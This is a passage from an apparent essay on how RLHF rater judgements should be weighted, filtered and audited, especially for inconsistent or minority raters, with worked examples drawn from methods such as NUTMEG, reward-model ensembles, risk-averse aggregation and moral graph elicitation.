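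### What are raters for?

Whether a developer may set a rater's answers aside also depends on why anyone asked her. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possible roles:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. It stated openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences, and it tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.
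- **Evidence.** Raters help designers find something out, either about the world or about what a community thinks. In a 2022 project, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.
- **Authority.** Raters decide on behalf of the public, like a small legislature. Their answers bind the designers because of who the raters represent, even if the designers disagree.

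Coyne focuses mainly on raters who disagree with the designers or with each other, but we can use the same roles to decide what to do about someone who disagrees with herself. Suppose Elena reads a chatbot's advice on a three-day fast and calls it harmful, then rereads it two weeks later and calls it harmless.

| What Elena's answer is for | The question she is really answering | What her inconsistency justifies |
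|---|---|---|
| **Extending the designers' judgement** | Does this advice fit the company's policy? | Removing her, if others follow the policy better |
| **Evidence about a fact** | Would this advice injure people? | Perhaps giving her less weight |
| **Evidence about a community** | Do people find this advice irresponsible? | Keeping both answers |
| **Authority** | Should the chatbot be allowed to give this advice? | Asking which answer she stands by, and counting it |

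Under the extension model, Elena has no more right to influence the result than a translator has to change a speech. This is the only role in which doing the job badly is almost enough to justify removing her.

If a rater is giving evidence about a fact, a developer should still hesitate to remove her. A rater who is right 70% of the time is unreliable, but the majority of three such raters will be right about 78% of the time if their mistakes are independent. Discounting a rater makes sense if the developer has checked her accuracy, but inconsistency on one question shows only that she was wrong once.

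Evidence about a community is different, because indecision is part of what the developer wants to know. Suppose 40 out of 100 people firmly consider the advice irresponsible, 20 firmly consider it acceptable, and 40 waver evenly between the two. On any given day, about 60% will call it irresponsible. If the developer drops the waverers, the figure rises to 67% and the community looks more decided than it is.

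Under the authority model, Elena's preferences count whether or not they are consistent. Similarly, a voter who changes her mind between elections keeps her vote, and she doesn't have to prove that she has a settled philosophy. Excluding inconsistent people would also make the group less representative, and the group's authority comes from being representative.

However, few raters can claim this authority today. Coyne argues that being hired does not give a rater authority. The group must be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company must agree, at least implicitly, to be bound by its decisions. Most paid raters in this field do not meet the first condition, and a company can avoid the second by never agreeing. Even a random sample would not help someone who cannot read the advice on fasting, unless the organizers found another way to ask her. Coyne also says a rater's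 view of harm must be reasonable, a requirement that could again filter out unusual opinions.

Coyne recommends choosing the role to suit the question. Judging whether a medicine's dose is correct requires evidence, and judging whether a song's lyrics are offensive requires evidence about a community. A company may decide for itself how excited its chatbot should sound. Coyne would give the public's representatives authority over politically controversial matters, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election.

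Many questions do not fit neatly into one role. Elena's judgement about fasting depends partly on what fasting does to the body and partly on how much risk adults should be free to take. Coyne suggests splitting such questions up, so that Elena's judgement might count for less on the medical part and fully on the part about freedom. But someone has to decide how to divide the question and combine the answers, and Coyne accepts that the same three models apply to that decision too. The company will usually make that decision, and a company that finds its raters inconvenient has a reason to describe a political question as a matter of style.

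Instructions can also cause inconsistency by leaving the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whose idea of harmless they should use. Coyne thinks vague instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree with one another. Vague instructions could also explain why Elena disagrees with herself, if she thought about company policy the first time and her own opinion the second. In that case, the developer should rewrite the instructions and ask her again.

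Coyne warns against telling the public that participants have one role while giving them another. A company may be entitled to remove Elena because she does not apply its policy consistently. But if it removes her, it should take responsibility for the chatbot's behaviour rather than claim that the public decided it.

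## How can value learning take account of people whose choices are inconsistent?

Developers can choose from several methods, but none works for everyone. Some protect a minority's views only if the developer already knows who belongs to the minority. Others preserve disagreement even if the developer doesn't know who disagrees, but this causes difficulty when a system has to choose a single action. Asking better questions would probably help the most people for the least money, but some people cannot answer the questions in any form.

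### Estimating reliability within groups

Most methods for estimating reliability penalize dissenters because they assume that every question has one right answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes that assumption. Its statistical model closely resembles MACE, which treats a rater as either trying or spamming on each question. In NUTMEG, raters who are trying give their own group's right answer, which may differ between groups.

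The algorithm estimates the group answers and individual competence scores that best explain the data. In the earlier example of five raters, the two dissenters would no longer look incompetent if the developer knew they belonged to a different group. But if the developer grouped the raters by age when the disagreement was about religion, the dissenters might score as badly as before.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, about 20% of them in a minority, with five raters answering each question. As the two groups disagreed more often, MACE and similar methods got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. When spam rose from zero to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority fell by only about 4% on average. The test favoured NUTMEG because each simulated group was unanimous and the simulated spammers answered at random, whereas Fleisig and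 colleagues found that most real spammers do not.

Small groups need far more data. With 10% spam and five answers per question, NUTMEG was right about 92% of the time for a minority making up 30% of the raters. For a 10% minority, it did not reach that accuracy even with 15 answers per question. When five raters are chosen at random, a 30% minority gives no answer to about 17% of questions, and a 10% minority gives none to about 59%. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of just collecting more answers. Their test on real data left out groups that had given 5% or less of the answers, so the smallest minorities got no estimate.

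In that test, language models trained on NUTMEG's output were better at predicting how different groups judged politeness, but not significantly better for offensiveness. The researchers think demographic groups did not differ systematically in how they judged offensiveness in this dataset. For example, people disagreed about whether encouragement is offensive if it contains a swear word.

NUTMEG also needs a group label for every rater, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that such labels are often missing. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead inferred groups from who agreed with whom. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, they sorted 11 raters into groups of three, three and five, and took a majority vote within each group. Across 40 datasets, this produced better classifiers than an overall majority vote or a separate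 model for each rater. But they scored the classifiers against the overall majority's labels, so the improvement does not show that minorities were better represented. Agreement is also weak evidence of a shared outlook, since raters who copied their answers from the same chatbot would agree too.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also keep the whole spread of raters' judgments without sorting people into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models, each with its own consistent ranking and a share of the total weight. If 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a polite one, then reward models with about 70% of the weight should score the blunt answer higher. In the paper's experiments, these ensembles matched the raters' split more closely than the best possible single reward model.

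This method suits people who waver, because it doesn't weight raters by reliability. A rater who picks each answer half the time adds support to both. The method can also preserve part of a cycle, such as that of the shopper who preferred ornament box A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three equally weighted reward models could rank the boxes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three would match her preference on each pair, whereas a single reward model would treat her as indifferent. But spammers also keep their influence.

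Small minorities can still disappear. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that represent extreme views and still match the overall split in raters' preferences fairly well. Suppose 95% of raters always prefer short answers and 5% always prefer long ones. If the developer removes the reward model that represents the 5%, the ensemble's share for short answers rises from 95% to 100%. The researchers measure error by squaring that gap, so the error is only 0.0025 even though the ensemble no longer represents the minority.

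### When the system has to act

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use such an ensemble. The system can present several answers or merge them into one, let the user pick a point of view, or choose a reward model at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice is fine for poems, but if 10% of raters thought a chatbot should explain how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, one in ten people who asked would get the instructions.

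Presenting several points of view does not determine what to recommend either. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that language models usually discussed the values on both sides of a medical dilemma but gave highly consistent recommendations. A patient with unusual priorities might therefore see them described fairly and still get the same advice as everyone else.

If the system can give only one answer, it can choose one that few people would hate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduced reward models that give each response a range of scores instead of a single number, which makes it possible to see when a high average hides strong objections. *DARC* (2026) offers a rule for choosing between such responses. It is based on a standard measure of risk,

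$$V = -\frac{1}{c}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-cR}\right],$$

where $R$ is how satisfied a randomly chosen person would be and $c$ is how cautious the system should be. Suppose everyone would rate answer A at 6 out of 10, while 90% of people would rate answer B at 8 and the other 10% would rate it at 0. B has the higher average, 7.2. With $c$ at 0.1, B still wins, by 6.8 to 6. With $c$ at 1, B's value falls to 2.3 and A wins. Somebody has to choose $c$, and that choice decides how much the unhappy 10% matter.

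DARC treats both noise in people's ratings and real disagreement as reasons for caution, so a zero from someone who was confused still lowers B's value.

### Giving objections more force

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving some people more say than others in some cases. Copyright holders might get a veto over an AI system that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. For judgements about harm, developers might select the raters whom the harm would affect most, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. One reason is that people exposed to a harm often know more about it.

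Yudkowsky also made it easier to block an action than to start one, but his rules still give a muddled objection less weight. A rule meant to protect people with cognitive disabilities should not require their objections to be consistent. Suppose a care robot may start washing a woman with dementia only if it is 90% sure she wants a wash, and must stop if there is at least a 20% chance that she is objecting. She says yes, then pulls her arm away. The robot stops without anyone having to work out which response was her true preference.

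If a robot stops washing a woman whenever she refuses, she may go unwashed for days. Steven Hoskin's council accepted his refusal of visits without asking why, and he was murdered. So when she refuses, the robot should stop and a person should come to find out what is wrong.

This approach works less well when one person's objection restricts everybody else. If the strictest rater in PluriHarms could decide what a chatbot refuses, the lenient raters would have even less say than under a consistency filter. They could object to the refusals in turn, so the result would depend on whether the designer treats answering or refusing as the default. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their objections. Objections should count most when they concern the objector's own body, home or belongings.

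### Changing the question before removing the rater

A strict consistency filter could exclude ordinary people. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median rater in PRISM gave clearly different scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated, although some of those differences were probably justified. The researchers want developers to build checks into data collection by repeating some items in later sessions, rewording others and varying the order. They acknowledge the expense and suggest starting with a small subset, but nobody knows how few checks would be enough.

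When someone gives contradictory answers, a developer could try the following before reducing that person's influence:

1. Show both answers and ask which one the rater stands by, or whether both are right in different situations.
2. Ask again in shorter sentences, with fewer options or with pictures.
3. Offer "don't know" and "it depends" as answers.
4. Let the rater bring someone to read the question aloud or explain it.

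Repeating some comparisons and following up on contradictory answers need not add much work. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons and repeats 5% of them. If people change their answers about as often as they did in the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, about 130 of the 500 repeats will produce contradictions to follow up. Together, the repeats and follow-ups add roughly 6% to the work. A rater who judges 100 pairs would see only about five repeats, far too few to measure that person's reliability, but the repeats from all the raters could still reveal which questions confuse people.

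Each step can create problems. People who lack confidence may choose "don't know" even when they have an opinion, and a helper may steer the answer. Developers should record when a rater had help and sometimes repeat the question with a different helper. Visual aids did not improve understanding in the small trial with Alzheimer's patients, so developers should also test whether their simpler questions are easier to understand.

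People's preferences may often depend on context. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 1,500 written responses from PRISM and found that people often distinguish what AI should do by default from what it should do if asked. For example, a man might want a chatbot to avoid sounding human unless he asks it to play a character. If a developer shows him pairs of answers without saying whether a character was requested, his choices may seem inconsistent.

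The options people are given matter as well as the wording, because someone whose preferred answer never appears cannot choose it consistently. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses written to reflect different values. The values in the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of these people's preferences.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that asking people about their general priorities reveals little about the concrete features they reward, such as length and formatting. Comments in people's own words were more informative. For example, length counted less in a response's favor when the rater had written, perhaps in an earlier conversation, that replies should be briefer. But personal information of any kind improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points,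 while a better model of everyone together improved them by 1.11 points.

Some developers save money by having an AI system simulate people's answers, which works better for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) estimate how well the training data represent each person, then ask for human answers where they would do the most good overall. If the designer defines overall good in a way that prioritizes the worst-represented people, someone who is hard to predict will get more questions, whereas a reliability filter would give the same person less influence.

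Preference data from people with cognitive disabilities seem to be scarce. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a related project in which raters judged whether sentences were ableist towards autistic people. The raters tried scoring sentences on a scale, answering a series of questions that an algorithm turned into a score, and ranking sentences. They then met and simplified the labelling scheme themselves. Developers could likewise have people with intellectual disabilities or early dementia try out and simplify preference questions, since they may notice a confusing question much sooner than the researchers who wrote it.

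### Standards for the system's role

Some people will not be able to answer even a well-designed question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment anyway. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful as evidence of these. They would instead align a system with a standard suited to its social role, such as what makes a good assistant or a safe driver. They point out that much RLHF already works this way, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally want it.

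The good assistant they describe admits that it is uncertain what a person wants, does not pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard, and leaves the decision to the person. It can do all of this even if the person's choices are inconsistent, so it could help the woman whose pizza preferences are circular to order dinner without first correcting those preferences.

But someone has to set the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate it, and they base its authority on fair agreement among "relevantly-situated rational actors". A man with a severe intellectual disability has a stake in how care robots behave, but he may be unable to negotiate or to count as a rational actor in this sense. Where real agreement is impossible, they would accept norms that people *would* have agreed to. Someone else would then have to imagine his side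 of the negotiation, which is substituted judgement again. It would be better to have a representative who knows him and has to report what he enjoys and resists instead.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use *thick models of value*, which record why something matters to people as well as what they choose. Such models could explain some apparent inconsistencies. If a woman wants honesty from her doctor one day and tact the next, both wishes may come from a broader value, such as wanting to be treated with respect. A system that recorded this value would not have to discard either wish.

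One existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, works as follows:

1. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It helps them move from a slogan or a verdict to what they would pay attention to when choosing. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up with helping the girl to connect the choice to her own faith and conscience.
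3. Participants judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another.
4. An algorithm uses those judgements to find the values that the group considers wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and the result were fair even if their own value did not win, which is impressive for such a divisive subject. But the interview filters out slogans and anything a person wants only as a means to something else, and the later steps favour values that other participants consider wise. People who cannot explain themselves to a chatbot may not get past the interview.

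Edelman and colleagues also want to separate values from "tastes, fleeting fads, addictions". Joseph Saikewicz, who communicated by gestures and grunts, had likes and dislikes but perhaps nothing that would count as a value on this account. A system that recorded only values might therefore record nothing about him. Any system that learns values should also treat comfort, distress and simple enjoyment as important in their own right. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", so there is time to include this.

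### Auditing the filter

Whichever method developers use, outsiders should be able to see whom it affects, but they often lack even basic information. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that only 29 gave the number of human raters, though some of the 94 used none. In 91% of the papers, the researchers did not specify whose values an AI system should follow.

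A useful audit would publish removal rates and average weights for each group and each viewpoint. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a filter applied to 1,000 raters:

| | Raters | Removed | Average weight of those kept | Share of raters | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 65** | 800 | 5% | 0.90 | 80% | 85.7% |
| **65 and over** | 200 | 5% | 0.60 | 20% | 14.3% |
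| **Strict about harm** | 700 | 5% | 0.90 | 70% | 75% |
| **Lenient about harm** | 300 | 5% | 0.70 | 30% | 25% |

Each older rater who remains counts for only two-thirds as much as a younger one, yet a developer who published only the removal rates, which are identical for both groups, could say that the filter treats everyone equally. Suppose 46% of the younger raters and 70% of the older ones prefer longer explanations. By headcount, 50.8% of raters prefer them. With the older raters' lower weight, the figure falls to 49.4%, so the chatbot learns to give shorter explanations.

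Unequal weights do not prove that the filter is unfair. Perhaps the older raters found the software difficult, or more of them were guessing. The developer could compare the two groups on questions with known answers and watch a few people from each group do the task. Estimates for small groups will be uncertain and should come with a margin of error. If a group has only three members, publishing its average weight could reveal too much about them.

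Checking only the final model can miss the problem. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts that half of all people prefer A.

Replacing a person's stated wish with an inferred one requires a separate check, because it changes neither the number of people included nor the weight each person receives. Developers could record how often a system acted on an inferred wish that differed from the stated one, and how often the person accepted the change when told about it. They should also publish how many people started the rating task but gave up, since their answers never reach the filter.

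Raters need a way to contest the filter's results. A rater could see the weight given to her answers and which answers lowered it, explain those answers, and ask for a review by someone who did not design the filter. This would give spammers some information about how to avoid detection, so a developer might reveal only a sample of the answers. Developers should keep the answers they reject so that they can restore them if a rater's challenge succeeds.
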